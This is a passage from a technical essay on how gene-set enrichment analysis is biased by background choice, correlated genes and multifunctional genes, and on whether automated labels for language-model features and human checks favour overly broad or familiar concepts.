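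Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024) found in *Two subtle problems with over-representation analysis* that some programs delete all genes without annotations from the background list, even if the user chose that list carefully. Suppose an experiment measures 12,000 genes, of which 6,000 have annotations, and a term has 120 members. If 60 of the 100 genes on the user's gene list have annotations, the expected number of hits is $100 \times 120/12{,}000 = 1$ with the full background. It is $60 \times 120/6{,}000 = 1.2$ if the program drops the unannotated genes from both the gene list and the background. The smaller background removes some annotation bias, since it compares annotated genes only with each other. But the deleted genes were measured and could have been on the gene list, so the user is testing for enrichment relative to annotated genes instead of all measured genes, possibly without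 knowing it.

The other problem they describe concerns the number of tests. Researchers who test thousands of terms usually control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the terms they call significant. The standard procedure sorts the $p$-values of all $m$ terms from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q$$

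where $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept, often 0.05. All terms up to that rank count as significant. Some programs use too small a value of $m$. A program that tests 5,000 terms but counts only 1,000 makes the threshold at every rank five times too lenient. Ziemann and colleagues show that the damage from both problems depends on the collection of terms, the length of the list and the noise in the data.

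### Shuffling genes or shuffling samples

Some methods use a score for every gene instead of a list of genes that pass a cut-off. The best known, gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), ranks all genes by how much their activity differs between, say, patients and healthy people, then measures whether a term's genes cluster at one end of the ranking. Researchers can shuffle either the genes or the samples to test whether a term's score is unusually high. *Gene Set Analysis* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2020) explains why this choice matters.

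Shuffling genes means replacing the members of the term with random genes, typically about a thousand times, and counting how often the random set scores higher. This keeps the measurements fixed and breaks the link between genes and terms. Unfortunately it also breaks up groups of genes that are active together, and genes in the same term often are. If $m$ genes have scores with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean score is

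$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

For 100 genes and a correlation of only 0.03, the factor in brackets is 3.97, so the standard deviation of the mean is about twice what it would be for uncorrelated genes. A two-sided test that ignores this would give about 33 per cent false positives instead of the intended 5 per cent. The real term can therefore appear significant only because its genes are correlated.

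Shuffling samples avoids this error. The researcher leaves the measurements and annotations unchanged, reassigns the labels "patient" and "healthy" at random, and recalculates the scores. This preserves the correlations between genes, so the shuffled scores vary as widely as they should.

Tamayo and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing GSEA with a simpler method that ignores correlation, as Maleki and colleagues describe. On data from a pancreas study, the simpler method called 42 per cent of gene sets significant, almost five times as many as GSEA. When Tamayo and colleagues shuffled the sample labels 1,000 times, leaving almost no real effects to find, GSEA reported almost no significant sets but the simpler method still reported many. Its higher count on the original data is therefore weak evidence that it is better at finding real effects. *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis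 Methods* confirmed that small correlations between genes are enough to give one popular method too many false positives, while a newer method, CAMERA, did not have this problem.

Shuffling samples requires many samples. With three patients and three healthy people, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so $p$ can never be below 0.05, which is too high to be useful when testing thousands of terms. Small studies therefore often shuffle genes instead.

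The two methods also test different hypotheses. Shuffling genes tests whether a term's genes changed more than other genes did, while shuffling samples can test whether the term's genes changed at all. Nearly every term might pass the second test in a disease that affects half the genome. GSEA with shuffled samples is a hybrid, because its score still compares the term's genes with the rest.

Neither shuffling samples nor shuffling genes corrects for multifunctionality. Shuffling samples leaves TNF with all its terms, so if its activity really differs in patients, it raises the scores of all those terms. Shuffling genes picks random genes regardless of how many annotations they have, so a term full of well-studied genes is compared mostly with little-studied ones.

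### Keeping the annotation counts

A null model can correct for this by preserving how many annotations each gene and each term has. Here is a database with six genes and four terms:

| Gene | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
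| Members | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Suppose an experiment gives a list of two genes, A and B. Both belong to term 1, and the hypergeometric test gives $p = 3/15 = 0.2$. A list of A and C gives the same value for term 1, since C belongs to it too.

We can now shuffle the table without changing any of its totals, for example by moving C's annotation from term 1 to term 2 and D's from term 2 to term 1. A and B must each keep all four terms because their totals are four. C, D, E and F must each have a different term, which allows 24 arrangements. A and B both belong to term 1 in all 24, so $p = 1$ for the first list and its two hits are no evidence of enrichment. C belongs to term 1 in only 6 of the 24, so $p = 0.25$ for the list of A and C. With real numbers of genes, such differences decide which terms count as enriched.

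Glass and Girvan (2012), in *Annotation Enrichment Analysis*, reach a similar result by leaving the table intact and drawing random genes and terms from it. They count the annotations linking the genes on a list to a branch, which is a term and all the narrower terms below it. They then draw random genes until their annotation total roughly matches that of the list, draw random terms to match the branch in the same way, and count the links between them. The $p$-value is the share of draws with at least as many links as the real list. In the small table, A and B together have eight annotations. The only other sets with exactly eight are {A, C, D, E, F} and {B, C, D, E, F}. Each also has two hits in every term, so $p$ is again 1.

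Fisher's exact test, the usual method, was first tested on 200 artificial lists of 200 random genes each. The average number of annotations per gene ranged from 21 to 65 across these lists, compared with 43 for all genes. None of the lists had any biological meaning, but those with more annotations looked more enriched. Correcting for the number of terms did not solve this, because it barely changes the order of the terms. The new method's results did not depend on the number of annotations.

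Glass and Girvan next tested 309 published gene lists, mainly from cancer and stem cell research. All but four had more annotations per gene than the average, and 99 had more than any of the artificial lists. This is better evidence than the indirect signs in the previous section that real lists tend to contain well-annotated genes, though these lists come from heavily studied fields. Glass and Girvan then replaced the real branches with meaningless ones, each made of random terms that together covered about as many genes as a real branch. Fisher's test gave almost as many significant results with the meaningless branches as with the real ones. Their own method gave none with the meaningless branches, and fewer than Fisher's test with the real ones.

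Glass and Girvan also argue that their results make more biological sense, for instance because immune lists group with immune terms. This is a plausibility check. Fisher's test also linked immune lists to immune terms, so the meaningless branches are stronger evidence.

The method takes substantial computing time, with a million random draws for the published lists. Glass and Girvan tried to replace the draws with a hypergeometric formula that counts annotations instead of genes, but the formula treats annotations as independent and produced even more significant results than Fisher's test. Even with unlimited computing, genes like A and B cannot provide evidence for one of their functions over another. If the experiment really was about term 1, the corrected test would miss it.

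### Discounting multifunctional genes

ErmineJ, an enrichment program from Pavlidis's laboratory, corrects the gene scores instead of the null model. It calculates each gene's multifunctionality, checks whether the scores from the experiment correlate with it, and if necessary adjusts them by regression. In its simplest form, this means fitting

$$y_a = \alpha + \beta s_a + e_a$$

where $y_a$ is the score of gene $a$ in the experiment and $s_a$ is its multifunctionality, and then using the remainder $e_a$ as the new score. The annotations stay fixed and nothing is shuffled. The adjustment removes the part of a gene's score that its multifunctionality predicts, whether that part came from bias or from biology.

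ErmineJ's developers advise against simply deleting multifunctional genes, because no clear line separates them from other genes and many of them are important. They report that strong correlations between scores and multifunctionality are uncommon, but that even very weak ones can strongly affect the enriched terms. The program makes no correction if the scores are not biased or if there are hardly any enriched terms, so a top term full of multifunctional genes can remain at the top. The developers acknowledge in the documentation that in such a case "there is something fishy about that top group".

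It is hard to measure whether any such correction improves the results, because nobody knows the right answer for a real gene list. Ballouz, Pavlidis and Gillis (2016), in *Using predictive specificity to determine when gene set analysis is biologically meaningful*, therefore measured whether an enrichment result is robust and whether it is specific to the list that produced it, neither of which requires knowing the right answer. They used simulations, a public collection of published gene lists, and four case studies on autism, schizophrenia, lack of oxygen, and proteins that bind to the stem-cell protein Oct4. They ran the Oct4 analysis with and without Oct4 itself on the list.

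Researchers found that heavily annotated genes are likely to turn up in the results of genomics studies, where they produce enriched terms that are not specific to the study. The significance of these terms is highly fragile because it rests on small counts. In the previous section's first example, five hits gave a $p$ of roughly 0.003. Removing one of the five genes raises $p$ to about 0.02, and removing two raises it to about 0.08. If those two genes each belong to several hundred terms, hundreds of results depend on whether the two genes are on the list.

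Ballouz and colleagues judged that recent methods for correcting the bias had made significant progress, though they have a stake in this conclusion because they offer their own software. Robust and specific results can still be wrong. The muscle terms in the bed-rest study might well remain if a few genes were removed, and they would differ from the terms in a liver study, but they could still reflect the tissue rather than the bed rest.

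Other methods reduce the influence of genes that belong to many terms. *Gene Set Overlap* (2020) shows such overlap in every database it examined. One method, PADOG, gives these genes less weight. It performed better than GSEA on KEGG gene sets in *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods*.

### Testing against later annotations

All of these corrections use the database as it stands. Predictions of gene function can also be tested against annotations added later. The best-known example is the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a series of challenges that began in 2010. The organisers publish a set of proteins, and teams submit predictions by a deadline. Over the next several months, curators add new annotations based on experiments, and the organisers then score the predictions against these.

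Fixing the predictions before the annotations exist removes the most direct form of circularity, because no team can train its algorithm on those annotations. But the separation is incomplete, because an annotation new to the database can come from an older paper, as many did in the kidney project. An algorithm that draws on published papers may therefore already have had access to the answer.

The new annotations also tend to go to genes that already have many. Suppose an algorithm makes 50 predictions about famous genes and 50 about obscure ones, and 30 in each group are correct. If researchers and curators confirm 40 per cent of the correct predictions about famous genes but only 2 per cent of those about obscure genes, they will confirm 12 in the first group and probably one or none in the second. The algorithm will appear to work only on famous genes, although it is equally good at both.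 A rival that ignores obscure genes would score almost as well, and an algorithm that ranks genes by multifunctionality could do well for the same reason that it did well on the original data.

Scoring usually counts unconfirmed predictions as errors, but a missing annotation may mean either that the gene lacks the function or that nobody has looked. Curators can record that a gene lacks a function, but they seldom do. *Defining the extent of gene function using ROC curvature* (2022) points out that this makes the field unusual, because researchers repeatedly train algorithms on the same genes, and genes used as negative examples keep becoming positive ones.

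If a share $c$ of the supposed negatives really have the function, and the algorithm ranks them as highly as the known members, then the measured AUROC is

$$(1-c)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

With a true value of 0.9 and a share of 10 per cent, this gives 0.86. A loss of this size matters mainly because it differs between algorithms. Missing annotations are concentrated among obscure genes, so an algorithm that ranks those genes highly loses more than one that favours well-known genes. Waiting longer would help only if researchers eventually studied the obscure genes too.

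### What researchers do in practice

Most published analyses have not adopted even the simplest corrections. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 186 open-access articles that reported enrichment results. Of the analyses that tested a list for overrepresented terms, 95 per cent used an inappropriate background list or did not describe one. The share that used an inappropriate list is lower, because the figure includes analyses that only failed to describe theirs. Researchers did not correct for the number of tests in 43 per cent of analyses.

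The survey's measures of journals and articles did not reveal any kind of journal in which these problems were less common. Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalysed seven sets of sequencing data and found that such mistakes change the results substantially.

The tools are part of the explanation. In 2011, Timmons and colleagues asked the makers of a commercial program to let users supply their own background list, and they did. But the Gene Ontology's own website still did not offer the option in 2015. The choice of program also still affects the results. *Benchmarking multiple gene ontology enrichment tools* (2026) found that popular programs differ in how they rank terms and how strict they are. Researchers also have little incentive to change. Timmons and colleagues remark that a team that has spent time and money on its data may not welcome losing its significant terms to a better background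 list.

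## Do automated labels favour familiar and broad concepts?

Automated labelling doesn't draw on a public database, but its parts correspond closely enough to those of an enrichment test to suggest where a similar bias could enter:

| Enrichment test | Automated labelling |
|---|---|
| Gene list from an experiment | Inputs on which the feature is active |
| Functional term | Label |
| Background list | Silent examples in the scoring test |
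| Number of annotations | Labeller's familiarity with a concept |

A feature that is active on a single legal phrase can look like a "legal text" feature, because the examples where the feature is inactive are usually random passages, few of which concern the law. Similarly, any gene list from muscle looks enriched for muscle terms when compared with the whole genome. Annotation counts may also have a counterpart, since a language model is trained on far more text about some concepts than others and may produce a well-known concept as a label wherever it roughly fits.

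The comparison is imperfect, partly because labels are open-ended, whereas an enrichment test can only use terms already in the database. A labeller can write "upper limits on quantities" for feature 4127 even if nobody has treated that as a category before. Labelling may therefore put unfamiliar concepts at a disadvantage, but it doesn't exclude them.

Scoring a label on fresh examples also tests its predictions against the network's activity on new text, which doesn't depend on what the labeller knows. An enrichment test instead looks up recorded annotations and takes them as given, so it can't show that they are incomplete. A labeller that offered "football" for every feature would score close to chance on most of them, so the fixed gene ranking that reached an AUROC of 0.90 has no direct equivalent here. Familiarity can only affect the choice between labels that the test fails to separate,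 so how much it matters depends on how demanding the test is.

### How a broad label earns a high score

Suppose a feature is active only on "habeas corpus", the name of a court order to bring a prisoner before a judge. The labeller reads twenty excerpts from judgments and textbooks and writes "legal text". The scorer then gets some passages that contain the phrase and some random passages from the web. It predicts that the feature is active on nearly all the passages with the phrase, since they are plainly legal, and on only a few of the random ones.

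Suppose a scorer identifies 95 per cent of the passages where a feature is active and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those where it is inactive. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, which looks excellent, but features are very rarely active. Paulo and colleagues put activating examples at fewer than one in 10,000 of the relevant contexts. At one in 10,000, a million passages contain 100 active ones, of which the scorer finds 95. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 passages. Only 95 of its 50,090 predicted activations are real, or about 0.2 per cent.

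This share is the label's precision. If the scorer identifies a share $s$ of active passages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of silent ones, and the feature is active on a share $\pi$ of all passages, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table compares the label "legal text" with the correct one, assuming the scorer wrongly flags one in 10,000 silent passages when given the correct label.

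| | "Legal text" | "Habeas corpus" |
|---|---|---|
| Active passages identified | 95% | 95% |
| Silent passages wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.01% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Predicted activations per million passages | 50,090 | 195 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 49% |

The correct label is about 250 times as precise, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.025 higher. A small test can't measure even that difference reliably. If a scorer makes no mistakes on 50 random passages where the feature is inactive, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which is higher than the rate assumed for "legal text".

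The broad label has some value, because it correctly describes the topic of every passage that activates the feature. But the feature is inactive on almost all legal text, so anyone who uses it to detect such text will miss nearly all of it.

### Which metrics notice?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 common metrics can detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. It illustrates the problem with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the three pets. Recall, the share of active inputs that the label covers, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't distinguish the right label from one that is too broad. Precision, the share of covered inputs that are active, is 1 for both "pet" and "dog", so it can't distinguish the right label from one that is too narrow. Intersection over union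 (IoU) divides the number of inputs that are both active and covered by the number that are either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so the right label scores highest.

The researchers turned this into two tests. They started with the best or correct concept for a neuron and a record of which inputs contain that concept. In the Missing Labels Test, they deleted about half of the positive entries at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they added random positive entries until there were about twice as many, which makes it too broad. A metric passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 in more than 90 per cent of cases on both tests, with real neurons from vision and language models and with simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

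These are the results for the real neurons:

| Metric | Notices a label that is too narrow | Notices a label that is too broad | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | No |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Correlation, top and random examples | 88% | 60% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Difference in mean activity | 60% | 99% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
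| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | No |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| Correlation, all examples | 99% | 100% | Yes |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Of the five metrics not shown, three failed and two gave inconclusive results.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC, the usual measures for detection and fuzzing, often miss labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to rarity, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of inputs and the correct label fits perfectly. A label that covers twice as many inputs still has a recall of 1, but it wrongly flags a share $p/(1-p)$ of the silent inputs. Balanced accuracy therefore falls by

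$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

For a neuron active on 30 per cent of inputs, this is 0.21, which is easy to notice. For a feature active on one input in 10,000, it is 0.00005. The F1 score falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases.

Random doubling is an artificial way to broaden a concept, but the researchers got essentially the same results with real broader categories.

Changing the metric doesn't help if the sample stays the same. Correlation passed when the researchers used all examples, but failed when they drew 25 from the most active 0.2 per cent and 25 at random, a mix similar to the standard one for simulation scoring. The F1 score has the same weakness. On a test set of 50 active and 50 random silent passages, the "legal text" label would get an F1 score of 0.95, because active passages make up half the set. Researchers can correct for this by weighting silent examples to match their true frequency,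 but they then need enough silent examples to estimate a very small error rate.

A metric can fail these tests and still be useful for ruling out labels that are plainly wrong. In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, mostly from the final layer of a classifier, and measured how well each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation over all examples scored highest at 0.88, followed by F1 at 0.81, balanced accuracy at 0.80 and recall at 0.67. The small gap between F1 and balanced accuracy suggests that most of the incorrect labels were easy to reject. Similarly, a scoring test with random silent examples is good at rejecting the label "football" for the habeas corpus feature but bad at rejecting "legal text".

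### Current practice

EleutherAI warned in 2024 that its own scoring methods favoured recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. Researchers still score labels this way. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) presents a small language model built to be easy to interpret. It is trained on children's stories, and only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in the relevant part of each layer can be active at once. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label 100 neurons and then use each label to classify 20 new examples, 10 where the neuron was active and 10 where it was silent. The average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons. The paper gives 0.5, the score for random guessing, as the reference.

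With ten silent examples, a label that wrongly flags 5 per cent of silent text makes no false positives in 60 per cent of tests. Averaging over 100 neurons reduces this noise, but even if every label had that fault, the average score would fall by only 0.025. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the same relative error lowers the score far more for a neuron that is often active. A neuron in the sparse model is active on about one token in a thousand, so a label twice as broad as it should be lowers its score by about 0.0005, whereas nothing limits activity in the ordinary models. Part of the gap could therefore come from how rarely the sparse neurons are active. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap is large and Korznikov and colleagues found a specific concept, such as planning verbs or loud noises, for each of the 20 neurons they examined by hand.

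The tests are small partly because of cost. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 features cost about 5 dollars and scoring the labels cost 45. Testing each label on 10,000 passages where the feature is silent would multiply the scoring cost many times. A cheaper option is to choose silent examples that are hard to classify. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with up to 50 active and 50 random silent examples per feature, plus a separate set of silent examples on which a similar feature is active.

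### How often are real labels too broad?

Some automated labels clearly name a more familiar or broader concept than the one the feature detects. Neuronpedia labelled one feature as web development instructions, but *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that text written from this description did not activate it. The feature responds to code in one programming language, Dart. Another Neuronpedia label, "English negative contractions using 'n't'", belongs to a feature that *SAGE* (2025) identifies as a detector of "can't". Both examples come from developers of rival labelling methods, who chose them to showcase their own tools, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

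In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence from random samples of 1,000 features. To measure what they call clarity, they had a language model write text from the label and checked whether this text activated the feature more strongly than ordinary text did. To measure responsiveness, they had the model rate how clearly existing passages expressed the concept and checked whether the feature was more active on passages that did. Both measures run from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). One feature that is active on the expression "under someone's belt" was labelled "belt". Its responsiveness was high because the passages that activate it contain the word "belt", but its clarity was low because most new sentences about belts do not activate it.

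This pattern was common among sparse autoencoder features. Neuronpedia's labels for a dictionary of about 16,000 features averaged 0.43 for clarity and 0.67 for responsiveness. For a dictionary of about 65,000 features, responsiveness was similar, at 0.64, but clarity fell to 0.29. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the labeller to name the exact one. Low clarity can also result from a wrong label or a model that writes unrepresentative text. But a wrong label should lower responsiveness too, so an overly broad label is the more likely explanation when only clarity is low. In a similar test of 300 labels, EleutherAI also found that a significant share failed to produce text that activated the feature.

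Labels for individual neurons seem to err by being too narrow. Puri and colleagues examined labels from a model that other researchers had trained to score well in simulation. Many of the neurons were strongly active on text unrelated to their labels, so the labels covered only part of what the neurons respond to. The problem was slightly worse than average among the tenth of neurons with the best simulation scores. This fits poorly with Puri and colleagues' own view that simulation favours broad labels. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may be hard to cover with any short label, even a broad one.

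Showing the labeller examples from all levels of activity would help with a label like feature 4127's, but Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly across levels can produce labels that are too broad. Automated labels can therefore be too narrow or too broad, but a test with random silent examples mostly penalizes the narrow ones. McCann argues that researchers who select labels by their scores on such tests will choose generic ones. That is plausible for rarely active features, though McCann did not test it on automated labels.

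Short labels can also make features seem broader than they are. Of the expert labels that McCann examined, 73 per cent are three words or fewer. The experts also left notes on 70 features, and more than half of these notes contain words such as "mostly" or "except". They labelled several features "plural nouns" but noted that these are active mainly in algebra or scientific contexts. An automated pipeline that keeps only a short label loses such qualifications.

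### Is there evidence of a bias towards the familiar?

The most relevant experiment uses Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Software can convert between the two without loss, changing a sentence's appearance but not its language, wording or meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne looked for features in the model Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, since such features probably respond to meaning. Karne then kept the features whose Neuronpedia-style labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", and checked whether they were also active on the Serbian versions.

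In layer 53, the deepest of the four that Karne tested, the features missed 30.1 per cent of the Serbian sentences and 7.3 per cent of the reworded English ones. They missed 34.6 per cent of the Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6 per cent in Latin script. In layer 16, the earliest, the gap between Serbian and English was much smaller (21.0 against 14.8 per cent), and the two alphabets gave nearly the same result. The order of the languages matches how common they are on the web, where English accounts for 40 to 45 per cent of pages, Russian for 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent. Cyrillic is also the less common of the two Serbian alphabets.

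The gap between English and Serbian is probably overestimated, because Karne selected features that were active on the English and Russian sentences. This selection doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet, so the difference between the two alphabets is more reliable. But the experiment concerns how familiar the network under study is with Serbian, not how familiar the labeller is with a concept. Karne used the wording of the labels only to remove features whose labels described surface form, and the results were statistically indistinguishable without that step. Changing the labeller could therefore hardly have changed the result, so the fact that two labellers gave the same pattern is weak evidence for Karne's suggestion that the failure lies in the features.

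The experiment does show that rarity can make a reasonable label too broad. "Olympic athletes" is too broad for a feature that often doesn't activate when the athletes appear in Serbian Cyrillic, and a test on random, mostly English passages would seldom reveal this. Puri and colleagues raise a related concern that they did not test. A labeller might name only the concept for a feature that is active in English, but also name the language for one that is active in another language. English would then be the unstated default, and labels for English features would be too broad.

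Comparing labellers tests the effect of familiarity more directly. Puri and colleagues gave six language models the same labelling task. Average clarity rose from 0.39 for the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, to 0.61 for GPT-4o, and responsiveness rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Larger models have more knowledge, but they are also better at spotting patterns and following instructions, and the smallest model often failed to answer in the required format. The evaluator was GPT-4o-mini, which may have favoured the two labellers with the highest clarity, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini itself, because of shared habits of description. Paulo and colleagues found little difference between labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human. This suggests that the labeller's knowledge is not the main limit on label quality for most features, but an average over hundreds of features could hide a large effect on a few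 specialist ones.

Agreement between labellers doesn't settle whether automated labels favour familiar and broad concepts. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use agreement among three labellers as a sign that a label is reliable, but acknowledge that the labellers may agree because they share biases.

None of these studies separates the labeller's familiarity with a concept from the clarity of the feature. Regressing scores on how often each concept appears in text would not separate them either, because a positive correlation could come entirely from the features. Frequent concepts may have clearer features because the network saw more examples of them in training, and dictionaries mainly contain features for frequent concepts, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports.

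A better study would use artificial features whose meaning is known and perfectly clear. Researchers could define each one by a rule, such as "active on this legal term and nowhere else", and mark up real text accordingly. Half of the rules would involve well-known concepts and half obscure ones, with the same number of examples and the same rate of activity. Several labellers would describe every feature, including one model before and after extra training on, say, property law. The researchers would measure each labeller's knowledge separately with a quiz, and then fit

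$$y_{il} = \alpha_i + \beta_l + \gamma K_{il} + e_{il}$$

where $y_{il}$ is the score of labeller $l$'s label for feature $i$ and $K_{il}$ is that labeller's knowledge of the concept. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything that makes a feature easy or hard for all labellers, including its clarity, and $\beta_l$ absorbs each labeller's general ability. The remainder is $e_{il}$. A positive $\gamma$ would mean that labellers do better on the concepts they know, over and above both.

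The study would have to score each label by comparing it with the rule on closely related text. A second language model might have the same gaps in knowledge as the labeller, and random passages would not show when a label is too broad. The study should also record how much text each label covers. If labellers describe an obscure legal term only as "legal text" but name a famous one exactly, unfamiliarity is a cause of broad labels.

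Some of the rules could make a familiar category conflict with the evidence, for example by making a feature active on every American state except Texas. A labeller that relies on prior knowledge would write "American states" even when the excerpts include mentions of Texas where the feature is inactive. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) uses a comparable contrast for a method in which language models describe internal activations. Its test items include nouns that the model already associates with a particular colour, gender, culture or age, and others for which it has no clear preference. Artificial features could establish that labellers favour familiar concepts, but the size of this bias in practice would depend on how many features in real dictionaries correspond to concepts that are unfamiliar to labellers.

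## Are human judgements of plausibility a safer check?

It seems natural to check automated labels against human judgement, because people don't share all of a language model's gaps and habits. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) calls human evaluation the "gold standard" for interpretability. But human evaluation can mean several tasks, some much easier to pass than others.

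### Rating, intrusion and forced choice

In a rating task, people look at a feature's examples and judge how much sense they make. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) scored features from 0 to 100, giving randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features an average of 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons an average of 32.6. In an intrusion task, people see several examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and try to pick the odd one out. In a forced-choice task, they see two inputs and choose the one they think activates the feature more.

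| Task | Can the answer be wrong? | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how coherent the examples are | No | None |
| Choose the better of two labels | No | None |
| Find the intruder among five examples | Yes | 20% |
| Choose which of two inputs activates the feature | Yes | 50% |

A plausibility rating can't be wrong, because nothing in the network determines the right answer. If a rater sees a pattern that isn't there, the feature gets a high score. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) likewise describes choosing the better of two explanations as a test of face validity, but treats intrusion tests as a form of prediction.

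Ratings are more informative when they compare two kinds of feature, because the result can contradict what the researcher hoped to show. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged whether features from a new type of autoencoder and from the ordinary type were interpretable. The new type scored only 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, too small a difference to establish which was better ($p = 0.06$).

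A task that people can fail may still be too easy. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine image-recognition networks on more than 1,900 people. Each person saw images that activated a unit most and least strongly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. When the new images also came from the extremes of the unit's activity, people were right about 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers repeated the test on two networks using slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activity. People had learned what the strongest examples had in common, but much less about how the unit behaved in general.

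Intrusion tests have a similar weakness. If four passages contain "habeas corpus" and the fifth is a recipe, anyone can find the intruder by noticing that the others are about law. A test with similar texts is harder. In *SAEExplainer*, three people saw a label and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activated the feature. With the best labelling method, they picked the activating text for 43.67 of 50 features on average, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

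### An illusion in BERT

People can also see a real pattern in a neuron's top examples and still be wrong about the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from 2018, and looked at which ones activated individual neurons most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a collection based on Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one collection would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

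To measure how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether these were top examples or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
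| Random sentences | 29 | 4 | 11 | 14 |

On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together, so that the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions, so each has its own cluster at the far end. The annotators were usually right that the sentences had something in common, but this was not necessarily what the neuron detected. They also saw patterns too readily. Judging by the table, a single annotator found one in about a third of the random sets.

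These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they concern single neurons and whole-sentence activations in an old model, but later work has found related problems in sparse autoencoder features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), labels scored much lower on random text than on a mix of random text and top examples, although they still did better than the baselines. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) examined features that seemed to track whether a question can be answered and found that they transferred inconsistently between datasets. The performance of simple classifiers trained directly on the network's activations also varied widely on new datasets, so the problem is not specific to autoencoders.

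Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for features that fail to activate when they should. They gave a language model 15 examples of text that activates a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. That is a small minority, but the researchers had already excluded about 80 per cent of the features they sampled for being rare or often failing to activate on shortened excerpts. They acknowledge that this may have favoured simpler features.

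They then asked people to compare the texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. People rated 79 per cent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of other texts that did activate the feature. The features were responding to some difference that people could hardly see, so even careful reading of the examples would not have exposed the problem.

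### What happened in topic modelling

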